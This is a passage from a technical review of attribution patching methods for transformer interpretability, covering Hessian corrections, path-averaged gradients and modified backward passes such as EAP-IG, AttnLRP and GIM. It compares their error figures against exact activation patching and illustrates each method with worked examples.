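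None of this tests Kramár and colleagues' claim about keys and queries, because the study does not patch either. Its main comparison omits AtP\*, their corrected method, on the grounds that it works at a different granularity. An appendix includes a reimplementation, which lowered the error on Pythia-410M's heads from 4.4 to 2.9 per cent, while the Hessian correction lowered it to 1.0 per cent. But this test patches the heads' outputs, which come after the softmax that AtP\* recomputes. The reimplementation also differs from the method Kramár and colleagues describe. It linearises the softmax in the backward pass instead of recomputing it exactly, and it suppresses gradients from components whose activation region changes instead of removing one layer's gradient at a time.

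Both accounts can therefore be true, even of the same softmax. When a softmax saturates, the error is local for the query that feeds it directly and downstream for an earlier head that supplied the information in that query. AtP\* corrects the query's score. A Hessian correction could in principle correct the earlier head's score as well, if a second-order term were enough to describe a saturated softmax.

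### What the correction achieved on attention heads

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on fourteen model-task combinations, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were name completion, factual completion, and a task with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should prefer a later year. They measured the log-probability of the correct next token. The table gives some of their top-5 errors, measured as before on the five heads with the largest exact effects.

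| Model and task | First-order | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| GPT-2, years | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
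| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

The paper's table does not support the claim in its text that one step reduces the top-5 error on attention heads by 72 to 90 per cent. The median reduction across the table's fourteen combinations is about 26 per cent. Only Gemma-2-2B on the years task reaches the claimed range, with the error falling from 7.41 to 0.62 per cent, and a note to the table calls that task incompatible with Gemma's tokenizer. The figures of 72 and 90 per cent match a different measure in the appendix, the median error over all heads, which fell from 4.1 to 1.1 per cent in Pythia-410M and from 5.4 to 0.5 per cent in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The correction works well for a typical head but much less well for the five heads that matter most. Zhang and Wang note that attribution patching tends to underestimate heads whose activations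 change a lot, and a second-order term is also least adequate when the change is large.

Their featured example is head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2. On the name task its exact effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of 144, but its first-order estimate is 0.174, which ranks 27th. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, so someone who checks only the top twenty heads would now find it. But that term accounts for only 0.230 of the missing 0.591, so about 60 per cent of the first-order error on this head lies in the remainder.

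More accurate estimates do not always produce a better ranking. On the same task, the correlation between the estimated and exact rankings of all heads (Kendall's tau) was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after it. But the correction did help identify the top five on the years task in GPT-2, where the estimates recovered 70.1 per cent of the true top five without it, 72.5 per cent with one step and 83.2 per cent with five.

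The results for Pythia-410M on names are harder to explain. Zhang and Wang attribute the jump to 47.48 per cent to a step too long for the expansion, and taking five steps does reverse it. But if the remaining error were a Taylor remainder, it should keep falling steeply with more steps. Combining the estimates from 5, 10 and 20 steps reduced it only from 18.03 to 17.57 per cent. Averaging the gradient along the same path gave 17.26 per cent with ten points and 18.47 with 35. In theory both methods converge to the exact effect, but on the factual tasks, too, their results differ by no more than about half a percentage point while both remain 30 to 65 points away from the exact effects. The paper does not establish why. The output may change too abruptly somewhere along the path for any of these step counts to capture, or the path and the exact measurement may not use quite the same patch.

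### A score that flags unreliable estimates

The curvature term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define the reliability score

$$\tilde R = \frac{|d^\top H d|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|},$$

the size of the second-order correction relative to the first-order estimate. A high score means an unreliable estimate. When the remainder is small, $\tilde R$ is close to the error as a fraction of the estimate. For head 11 in layer 4 it was 1.32, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3, although the actual error was 3.4 times the estimate.

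In a test on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 per cent of the measurements and caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but 64 per cent of the flags were false alarms. The score performed much better without the quarter of components with the smallest changes or the smallest effects, where even a trivial absolute error can be a large relative one. In GPT-2, correcting only the components with a score above 0.1 kept 97 per cent of the benefit of correcting all of them, with 28 per cent of the computation.

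The score doesn't detect errors that arise when the curvature is zero at the starting point but not along the rest of the step. At an attention weight of exactly 0.5, the sigmoid has zero curvature, so $\tilde R$ is 0. But if the weight rises to 0.999, the first-order estimate is more than three times too large.

### Deep saturation

The attention weight shows how the second-order correction behaves when a function is flat at the start and steep further on. As before, one score changes and the weight is a sigmoid of that score. The last column uses the gradient halfway through the step.

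| Change in weight | True change | First-order | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | Midpoint gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.093 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.356 | 0.476 | 0.403 | 0.424 |
| 0.001 to 0.9 | 0.899 | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.948 | 0.721 |
| 0.9 to 0.001 | −0.899 | −0.819 | −3.803 | −0.931 | −0.721 |
| 0.5 to 0.999 | 0.499 | 1.727 | 1.727 | 0.514 | 0.205 |

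The correction works as expected in theory for the small change. For the rise from 0.001 to 0.9, it multiplies the estimate by more than five, but the result is still only 6 per cent of the true change because the curvature in the flat region is as small as the slope. In the opposite direction, it makes an estimate that was only 9 per cent too small much worse. The slope at 0.9 increases as the score falls, and the correction extends that increase over the whole step, even though the slope peaks and then falls partway through. Something similar may have happened in Pythia-410M.

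GELU can be worse still. When the neuron input moves from −3 to 2, the first-order estimate of −0.06 has the wrong sign. The curvature at −3 is also negative, so the second-order correction moves the estimate to −0.45, further from the true change of 1.96.

An inactive ReLU has zero slope and zero curvature, so the correction adds nothing. Zhang and Wang assume a smooth output, which excludes ReLUs, and they flag any component whose estimate is exactly zero. But the estimate may not be zero if the component also affects the output through another path. For example, if the output is $0.1a + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1)$ and $a$ moves from 0 to 2, the estimate is 0.2, the true change is 1.2, and the reliability score is 0.

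Taking five steps works on the sigmoid because some of the steps start in the steep region. The five gradients alone, without their second-order terms, already give 0.80 for the rise from 0.001 to 0.9, so curvature explains little of the improvement. For a key or query, recomputing the softmax as Kramár and colleagues do gives the exact change in attention weight without any steps.

### The price of correcting one component

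A single Hessian-vector product can cover every component at once, but it then computes something other than the correction for a single patch. Write $G_{ij} = d_i^\top H_{ij}\, d_j$ for the interaction between the changes in components $i$ and $j$. If the program differentiates with respect to all the changes together, the correction it assigns to component $i$ is

$$\tfrac12\Big(G_{ii} + \sum_{j\neq i} G_{ij}\Big).$$

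Only $G_{ii}$ applies when component $i$ alone is patched. The other terms describe what would happen if other components changed too. Zhang and Wang define their correction with $G_{ii}$ only, yet they say it is efficient at large scale because of the calculation that handles all components together.

The interactions can be far larger than the term of interest. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, measured them for attention heads in Qwen3-8B on the name task. They divided the square root of the sum of the squared interactions by the size of $G_{ii}$. The median ratio was 5.8 with 32 heads and 77.2 with all 1,152.

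Isolating $G_{ii}$ exactly takes a separate backward pass for each component. An exact patch takes one forward pass, which requires less compute, and has no remainder. So if the reliability score flags a component, it makes more sense to measure its effect directly than to correct the estimate. The timings that Zhang and colleagues report for neurons in Gemma-2-9B support this. Error here is measured on the name task as the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects.

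| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Exact measurement of the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Exact measurement of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.24 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching every neuron in the layer. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence against the correction than the running times, because it left the other 14,080 estimates unchanged, and even a perfect correction of 256 neurons would have removed only a small part of the error.

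### Learning the correction from exact measurements

Exact measurements can also improve the estimates for components that nobody measures. Zhang and colleagues' Guided-AP, a method for correcting the error that many neurons share within a prompt, uses 256 exact measurements per layer. The researchers sort the neurons by the size of their first-order estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and measure 64 neurons drawn evenly from the groups. They add the median error of this sample to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron, and use the remaining 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. On the prompts in the table above, this reduced the error to 0.952 per cent and took 2.69 seconds per layer.

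The sample has to be representative, because the errors of neurons with large estimates are evidently poor predictors of the errors of ordinary ones. When the researchers shifted the other neurons' estimates by the median error of the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, the error nearly doubled on the name task, rose by 80 per cent on verb agreement and fell by 3 per cent on facts.

How much time Guided-AP saves depends on the task and the accuracy required. To bring the average error on the name task below 1 per cent, Guided-AP needed 2.08 seconds per layer, while exact measurement of the largest estimates needed 16.37 seconds. On verb agreement, measuring the 32 largest estimates exactly reached the same target in a third of Guided-AP's time. On facts, Guided-AP's error stopped at 1.20 per cent, above the target.

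Some of the shared error may come from rounding. Every exact effect subtracts the same base-run output, so a rounding error in that output shifts all the effects together. When Zhang and colleagues scored the same estimates against effects computed with a higher-precision final step, Guided-AP's advantage over plain measurement in Gemma-2-9B shrank from 17–26 per cent to 10–23 per cent. Most of the gain remained, so rounding is at most part of the explanation.

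They also tested whether corrections from one set of prompts would work on another. For the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts and recorded each measured head's average error. They then added that error to the head's average estimate over 100 new prompts, with no new measurements. On factual completion, this cut the error of the averages by 75 to 79 per cent in both models, even though only 13 to 18 per cent of the heads had been measured. This fits their observation that a few components account for most of the error.

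On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure raised the error by 52 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they measured each head on prompts where its estimate was large, and its error may differ on other prompts. The procedure gave no clear gain on verb agreement. Where the correction helps, they project that it saves computation overall only after about 500 to 2,700 prompts.

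The same experiment indirectly tests how much of the error is second-order. Instead of measuring exactly, Zhang and colleagues estimated each head's own curvature, $G_{ii}$, from Hessian-vector products, giving each head's change a random sign so that the interactions cancel on average. Correcting with half of that curvature reduced the error on facts by 46 per cent, but exact measurements of far fewer heads reduced it much more. Noise in the curvature estimates may explain some of the gap. The rest would be remainder, which no second-order term at the base run can capture. But the curvature correction helped on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, where the learned errors did harm.

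### Gradients from the middle of the step

A gradient taken halfway through the step removes the second-order error without a Hessian. For a single number,

$$\Delta = M'\!\left(a + \tfrac{d}{2}\right)d + \tfrac{1}{24}\,M'''\!\left(a + \tfrac{d}{2}\right)d^3 + \dots$$

If the slope changes at a constant rate, the midpoint gradient is too low over one half of the step by as much as it is too high over the other, so the errors cancel. On the sigmoid, it recovers 80 per cent of the change between 0.001 and 0.9 in both directions. But it can also overestimate the change. For a weight that rises from 0.001 to 0.999, the midpoint falls exactly where the curve is steepest, and the estimate is 3.45, about three and a half times the true change.

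*Whose Effect Is It?* proves that the error is third-order for patches that replace the whole state at one location. It tests this prediction on the last state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the next token. The median error of the midpoint estimate of a task's average effect ranged from 0.05 to 3.8 per cent across thirteen models. This is an easy case, since only the final normalisation and the linear map to the logits come after the patch. Gemma-2-9B, which also caps its logits with a tanh, fitted the prediction less well and is not among the thirteen.

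The study also gives a way to cancel the curvature term with less computation. Its mirrored test sets contain every pair of prompts twice, with the base and source runs exchanged. Averaging the ordinary first-order estimates over such a set amounts to averaging the slopes at the two ends of each step. This is the trapezoid rule for an integral, which explains why the midpoint error is predicted to be −0.5 times the trapezoid error. The two errors had opposite signs in 880 of 882 cases, and their median ratio was −0.52.

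Averaging attribution patching over both directions reliably cancels the curvature terms only if the patch replaces everything that differs between the runs. If a researcher patches a single head, the other components stay at their base values in one direction and at their source values in the other, so the two gradients are of different functions and their curvature terms need not cancel. A true midpoint gradient for a single head requires its own forward and backward pass, about three times the computation of patching the head exactly. This is worthwhile when one location has many candidate directions to compare, since one gradient there gives an estimate for all of them.

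## Do path averaging and altered backward passes repair the estimate in transformers?

Researchers designed integrated gradients and DeepLIFT to work around flat gradients in image classifiers, and similar methods exist for language models. Some average the gradient along a path between two prompts. Others change the backward pass at attention layers, gates and LayerNorm. Most of these methods aim to find a group of components that together perform a task. A method can get better at that while getting worse at predicting the effect of patching a single component.

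### Circuits and edges

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, define a circuit as a set of edges, each carrying the output of one attention head or MLP layer into the input of a later one. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges. To test a circuit, they run the model on the clean prompt but give every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt. If the model still does the task, the circuit is faithful. Their faithfulness score is 1 when the circuit performs as well as the whole model on the clean prompt, and 0 when it does no better than the model on the corrupted prompt. They look for circuits that recover at least 85 per cent of the model's performance with 1 to 2 per cent of its edges.

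Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the first-order estimate to edges. It scores the edge from component $u$ to a later component $v$ as $d_u \cdot \nabla_v M$, where $d_u$ is the change in $u$'s output from the base run to the source run, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of $M$ with respect to $v$'s input, taken in the base run. Here the base run is the clean run.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common output measure, makes every score zero. It measures how far the patched model's predictions are from its normal ones. In the base run the two are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is zero for every edge.

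### Averaging over blended prompts

Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), keeps the change $d_u$ but averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts:

$$d_u \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right).$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are the word vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts. If the clean prompt has "John" where the corrupted one has "Sally", the first of five steps uses a vector one fifth of the way from "Sally" to "John". The divergence has a nonzero gradient at these intermediate vectors, so researchers can use it with this method.

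Hanna and colleagues, using five steps, found that EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 Small, and more faithful on many of them. Circuits built from exact patching effects were sometimes more faithful than both. Earlier studies had judged such methods by how many components their circuits shared with circuits that researchers had found by hand. EAP and EAP-IG both did well on that test, so it did not reveal the difference in faithfulness.

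EAP-IG does not satisfy completeness for internal components, because their outputs need not change at a steady rate as the prompt changes. Suppose a component computes $u = x^2$ from the input $x$, and the rest of the network computes $M = u^2$. Patching $u$ from its value at $x = 0$ to its value at $x = 1$ changes the output by 1. The slope of $M$ with respect to $u$ is $2u$, or $2x^2$. EAP-IG averages this slope over evenly spaced values of $x$, so its score approaches 2/3 as the number of steps grows. Averaging over evenly spaced values of $u$ would give 1. Hanna and colleagues report that a related method, which interpolates the components' outputs, is about equally faithful but slower, because the computation it needs grows with the model's depth.

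### Moving everything or moving one component

EAP-IG changes the whole prompt at each step, so the activations of all the components change together. Activation patching changes the activation of one component and leaves those alongside it at their base-run values. The two methods can therefore give different results even when both are calculated correctly.

Suppose two components $a$ and $b$ each range from 0 to 1. The output is $ab$ if it needs both and $\min(1, a+b)$ if either is enough.

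| Output | Change in $(a, b)$ | Exact effect of patching $a$ alone | First-order estimate for $a$ | Average along the joint path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $ab$ | (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $ab$ | (1, 1) to (0, 0) | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| $\min(1, a+b)$ | (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\min(1, a+b)$ | (1, 1) to (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The first-order estimate predicts the single patch exactly in all four rows, while the joint-path estimate is off by half a unit in each. But the joint scores of $a$ and $b$ add up to the effect of changing both, and swapping the base run changes only their sign. Someone looking for a set of components that matter together would prefer the joint scores, since the single-patch scores miss both components in two of the rows.

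Estimating the effect of patching a single component requires a path that changes only that component's activation. Zhang and Wang tested this version on attention heads with ten steps. On the name-completion task in GPT-2, it cut the error on the five most important heads from 18.07 to 3.30 per cent. But it requires separate gradients for every head, which takes longer than patching each head exactly. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that one task would take about 25 days of GPU time.

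Moving all the components together takes only one forward and one backward pass per step, however many there are. In Zhang and Wang's timings, scoring all of GPT-2's edges on 100 examples took 1.6 seconds with EAP and 4.9 seconds with EAP-IG.

### A path that follows the gradient

*EAP-GP* argues that too much of the straight path used by EAP-IG lies in flat regions, where the gradient is near zero. For one edge in the name task, these regions covered the first and last fifths of the path. With five steps, EAP-IG takes gradients at fractions 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 of the path, so only those at 0.4 and 0.6 are strictly inside the steep part.

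The paper's method chooses the path as it goes. At each step, it measures the squared distance between the model's current output and its output at the corrupted end, then moves the activations in the direction that reduces this distance fastest. It divides the gradient of this distance by its length, so a small gradient still produces a full-sized step. The score is the average gradient along the path, multiplied by the difference between the activations at the path's two ends.

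On six tasks, with further tests on GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 XL, the resulting circuits were more faithful than those of earlier gradient methods. The largest gain on any one dataset was 17.7 per cent at the same number of edges. The circuits matched hand-annotated ones about as well as the earlier methods' circuits did, or better.

The method has some theoretical gaps. Each step takes its direction from the same slopes that vanish in a flat region, so at an inactive ReLU the step has no direction. Normalising the step helps only where the slope is small but not zero. The update also does not ensure that the path ends at the corrupted activation. Finally, a score that multiplies the average gradient by a straight-line difference does not equal the integral along a curved path, so it loses completeness.

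The paper's explanation of the gains is also open to doubt. It attributes the straight path's errors to scores that accumulate in flat regions, but a gradient near zero adds almost nothing to a sum. With only five steps, a likelier problem is that too few gradients come from the steep part. If so, taking more steps, or placing them where the output changes, might help as much as bending the path.

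### Holding attention and LayerNorm constant

Hao had tested layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on LSTMs, and in 2022 Ali and colleagues adapted it to transformers. They treated the attention weights and LayerNorm's scaling factor as constants. An attention head then becomes a fixed weighted average of value vectors, which is linear, so all the relevance flows through the values.

This rule removes the softmax's misleading slopes but doesn't estimate the softmax's effect, so queries and keys always get a score of zero. For the key that raises an attention weight from 0.001 to 0.9 and thereby adds 4.5 to a logit difference, the ordinary gradient gave an estimate of 0.045, and this rule gives zero.

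AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) also sends relevance through the attention weights. When a network multiplies two signals, such as an attention weight and a value, each gets half the relevance, which avoids counting the product twice. This is equivalent to dividing the gradient by two. For a product that grows from zero, halving gives the same result as averaging each factor over its starting and final values.

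AttnLRP does not use an average slope for the softmax. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, give its rule as

$$R_i = z_i\Big(R^A_i - p_i\sum_k R^A_k\Big),$$

where $z_i$ is an attention score, $p_i$ its weight and $R^A_i$ the relevance that has reached that weight. If $R^A_i$ is the weight times its gradient, $p_i g_i$, then

$$R_i = z_i\,p_i\Big(g_i - \sum_k p_k g_k\Big),$$

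which is the attention score times its ordinary gradient. A saturated softmax is as flat under this rule as it was before.

The relevances that the halving rule assigns also depend on the order of multiplication. You et al. take the product $x_1x_2x_3$ with the values 2, 3 and 4. If the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, the relevances are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, they are 12, 6 and 6. Yet setting any one of the three inputs to zero removes the whole output of 24. In two small attention networks without a softmax that computed the same function in different orders, the AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79.

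### Comparison with deleting one word

You et al. also compared the methods with leave-one-out effects, the change in a model's output after deleting one word. They used BERT, an older transformer, on SST and IMDB, two sets of film reviews labelled by sentiment. A second test removed words cumulatively, starting once from the top of each ranking and once from the bottom. A larger gap between the two results indicates a better ranking.

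| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Gap, SST | Gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Attention held constant | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

On SST, holding attention constant agreed much better with single deletions, and most of the improvement came from the middle and later layers. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. On IMDB, the two relevance methods performed almost equally. They suggest that longer reviews contain more correlated words, which would make any single deletion less informative.

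The first row matters more for choosing between the aims, because it shows that a method can pick better groups of words than exact single-deletion scores do. Leave-one-out scores are by definition perfect for single deletions, but on IMDB their gap was about half as large as those of the two relevance methods. Many words in a long review express the same opinion, so deleting one changes little, and leave-one-out ranks such words too low.

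### Relevance in place of gradients

*RelP* (2025) applies relevance propagation to attribution patching, multiplying the difference between two runs by relevance coefficients instead of gradients. The paper compared both estimates with exact patching on 100 name-completion prompts in eight models, from the 70-million-parameter Pythia to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2. The relevance-based estimates correlated more strongly with the exact effects, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs.

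These are large patches, for which Nanda had found ordinary attribution patching least reliable. The result is evidence that altered backward passes can improve estimates of single patches as well as circuits. But the correlation would still be 1 if every estimate were half the true effect, so a researcher can use such estimates to rank components but not to measure the size of an effect.

### Gates without a source run

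Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, go further by dropping the source run. They take the residual-stream direction that raises the target token's logit and propagate it through the model in one backward pass. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the direction that reaches it. They hold the normalisation factors constant and split each module's influence among its routes. In an attention head, the values get half and the queries and keys get a quarter each. In a gated MLP, the gate and the content get half each.

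For the gate, Jantsch and colleagues replace the slope of SiLU with the ratio of its output to its input. This ratio is the average slope between zero and the gate's current input, which makes it DeepLIFT's rule with a reference of zero. It does not help predict the effect of opening a closed gate. In the earlier SwiGLU example, opening the gate alone raises the output by 2.873, but the ordinary slope gave an estimate of −0.111 and the ratio gives 0.022, before the method halves it. An average slope corrects the estimate for a patch only if the average is taken over the change that the patch makes. For the softmax, they use AttnLRP's rule, which keeps the local slope.

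The method was tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by removing the highest-ranked heads and neurons, or by keeping only those. The score is the target's probability when only those components are kept minus its probability when they are removed, averaged over different numbers of components and given as a percentage of the original probability.

| Method | Factual completion | Name completion |
|---|---|---|
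| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 123.50 | 86.87 |
| Attribution patching | 81.39 | 84.39 |
| Size of each head's activation | 92.77 | 92.92 |

A score can exceed 100 because removing components that oppose the answer raises its probability. The new method scored much higher than attribution patching on facts but only slightly higher on names. Ranking heads by the size of their activations also beat attribution patching on both tasks. This baseline does not rank neurons, so the results are not fully comparable, but they suggest that a method can score well here without accurately estimating causal effects.

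A more informative test compared the method directly with activation patching over all 1,024 heads on 200 name prompts. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. Jantsch and colleagues give no figure for attribution patching on those prompts, so we can't tell whether the method improves on it. They also warn that the method may do worse in circuits with strong curvature or strongly interacting components, which is where the first-order estimate most needs correcting.

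### Attention that repairs itself

*GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) starts from a problem that also affects exact single patches. If a head gives three tokens attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0, the head's output is 1. When an experimenter removes the first attention score, the softmax shifts that token's weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The output falls to 0 only if the experimenter removes both scores. Edin and colleagues call this effect attention self-repair.

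The gradient with respect to the first token's score is zero for the same reason. It depends on the difference between the gradient for that token's attention weight and the attention-weighted average of these gradients over all the tokens, and here the two are equal. The softmax is steepest at the token's weight of 0.5, so the zero comes from redundancy, not saturation. It correctly estimates the effect of removing one score.

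To test whether this happens in real models, Edin and colleagues looked for attention heads in which several tokens contributed strongly. They removed the two largest attention scores separately and together, and measured the change at the head's output so that later layers could not compensate. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing both scores consistently had a larger effect than the two separate effects added together, and they report similar results for other models.

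They argue that both tokens deserve credit, using an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner at once and either shot alone would have killed him, both are responsible, even though he would still have died if one of them had not fired. By contrast, a component that starts to contribute only after another is removed should get no credit for the original output. Someone who wants to predict the effect of a single intervention can agree that both soldiers are responsible and still want each token's attribution to be zero.

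### Three changes to the backward pass

Gradient interaction modifications (GIM) leaves the forward pass unchanged and modifies the backward pass in three ways. It recomputes the attention softmax at a temperature of 2, which halves the attention scores before the softmax is applied. It treats LayerNorm's scaling factor as a constant. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals: attention weights and values, queries and keys, and gates and content in an MLP.

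A higher temperature spreads attention more evenly, which can weaken the cancellation. If the example's weights are instead 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the slope for the first score is 0.005. At a temperature of 2, the weights become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the slope rises to 0.031, or to 0.015 if the program also divides the slope by the temperature.

The same change makes a saturated softmax steeper. At a weight of 0.001, the slope increases from 0.001 to between 0.015 and 0.030. For a patch that raises the weight to 0.9, the estimated change goes from 0.009 to between 0.14 and 0.27, closer to the true 0.899. But for a patch that raises the weight only to 0.002, the new estimate is 10 to 20 times too large, because a fixed temperature does not adjust to how far the score moves. Recomputing the softmax for the actual patch, as Kramár and colleagues do, gives the right change in both cases.

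Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven models and six text-classification and question-answering datasets. They replaced words with spaces in order of their scores and measured the average fall in the model's output, as a fraction of its original value. The fall should be large when the highest-scoring words are replaced first and small when the lowest-scoring words are replaced first. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

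| Method | Highest first (higher is better) | Lowest first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Attention and LayerNorm held constant | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| AttnLRP | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| GIM | 0.62 | 0.26 |

GIM scored best on most combinations of model and dataset, though AttnLRP won several. The methods built for image classifiers did poorly, and on the first measure they were worse than gradient times input. For internal representations in Llama-3.2-1B, GIM was clearly better than attribution patching and integrated gradients in the early layers, but integrated gradients was slightly better in the middle and late layers.

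The gains came mainly from holding LayerNorm constant and halving the gradient at products, which gave a substantial improvement in every model even without the temperature change. Adding the temperature change improved results further in most models but sometimes worsened them in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish that this change works by correcting self-repair, because it also alters the backward pass in other ways.

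### Better circuits, worse single scores

Zhang and Wang instead tested how well GIM predicts the effect of patching a single attention head. Its error on the five most important heads was larger than attribution patching's in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 54.71% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.80% | 24.75% |
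| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 71.35% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 89.50% |
| GPT-2, years | 44.06% | 41.35% |

GIM also ranked heads less accurately than attribution patching. On facts in Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching found 46.2 per cent of the true top five heads, while GIM found 24.4 per cent. GIM found fewer of the right heads even on the one task where it had the smaller error.

Errors of this kind follow from GIM's rules. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit directly and another 1 through the value vectors of a later head, whose attention weights do not change. The effect is linear, so patching the head and taking the ordinary gradient both give 2. GIM gives 1.5, because it halves the gradient where the later head multiplies attention weights by values. In GIM's estimate, a route through two such heads keeps only a quarter of its effect. Halving is right when both factors change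 together from zero, because it splits their joint effect equally, but it is wrong when only one factor changes. Crediting redundant tokens causes a similar error, because it gives a positive score to a patch that has no effect.

This may not explain all of the measured error. Zhang and Wang followed GIM's public code, but they describe their change as removing the self-repair term from the softmax gradient and do not mention the temperature or the halving. In a smaller test on 20 prompts and all the heads of Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error from 4.4 to 2.6 per cent. Like the Hessian correction, GIM may help typical heads more than the most important ones.

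Scores that are accurate for single edges can still produce good circuits. Zhang and Wang used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) to compare EAP, EAP-IG and a five-step Hessian correction computed for each edge in isolation. The benchmark builds circuits of increasing size and gives each method two scores. For the recovery score, circuits use the edges that most favour the right answer, and the score is the area under the curve of recovered performance. Higher is better, and the score can exceed 1 because these circuits leave out edges that oppose the answer. The deviation score measures how far performance is from the full model's when circuits use the edges with the largest effects in either direction, so lower is better.

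| Model and task | EAP: recovery / deviation | EAP-IG: recovery / deviation | Hessian correction: recovery / deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 1.19 / 0.035 | 1.83 / 0.032 | 2.24 / 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | 0.27 / 0.041 | 1.64 / 0.019 | 1.76 / 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 / 0.086 | 1.15 / 0.070 | 1.33 / 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 1.28 / 0.045 | 3.29 / 0.054 | 2.15 / 0.054 |
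| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 / 0.071 | 1.58 / 0.078 | 1.97 / 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 1.43 / 0.037 | 1.60 / 0.043 | 1.94 / 0.017 |

EAP-IG improved on EAP's recovery score in all six cases but worsened the deviation score in all three Gemma tests. It is therefore better than EAP at finding edges that promote the answer, but not consistently better at reproducing the model's behaviour. The Hessian correction, which estimates the effect of patching one edge at a time, beat both methods on both scores in five of the six cases. The aims of estimating single-edge effects and finding a good circuit therefore often agree, and they conflict mainly when components are redundant or work only in combination. The comparison does not include GIM, RelP or EAP-GP.

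| Method | What replaces the slope in the base run | Problem it addresses | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Average gradient over blends of the two prompts | Flat gradient in the base run; joint effects | One forward and one backward pass per step, usually five steps |
| Integrated gradients for one component | Average gradient over that component's own change | Curvature in a single patch | One forward and one backward pass per step for every component |
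| EAP-GP | Average gradient along a path that follows the output's slope | Flat stretches of the straight path | Two gradients per step |
| Relevance propagation with constant attention | Zero slope for attention weights and LayerNorm's scale | Misleading slopes through the softmax | One forward and one backward pass |
| AttnLRP | Half the slope at products; the softmax keeps its local slope | Double counting at products | One forward and one backward pass |
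| RelP | Relevance coefficients | Poor estimates for the residual stream and MLP outputs | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | Ratio of output to input at gates; the softmax keeps its local slope | Need for a source run | One forward and one backward pass |
| GIM | Softmax slope at temperature 2, half the slope at products, constant LayerNorm scale | Attention self-repair | About the same as attribution patching |
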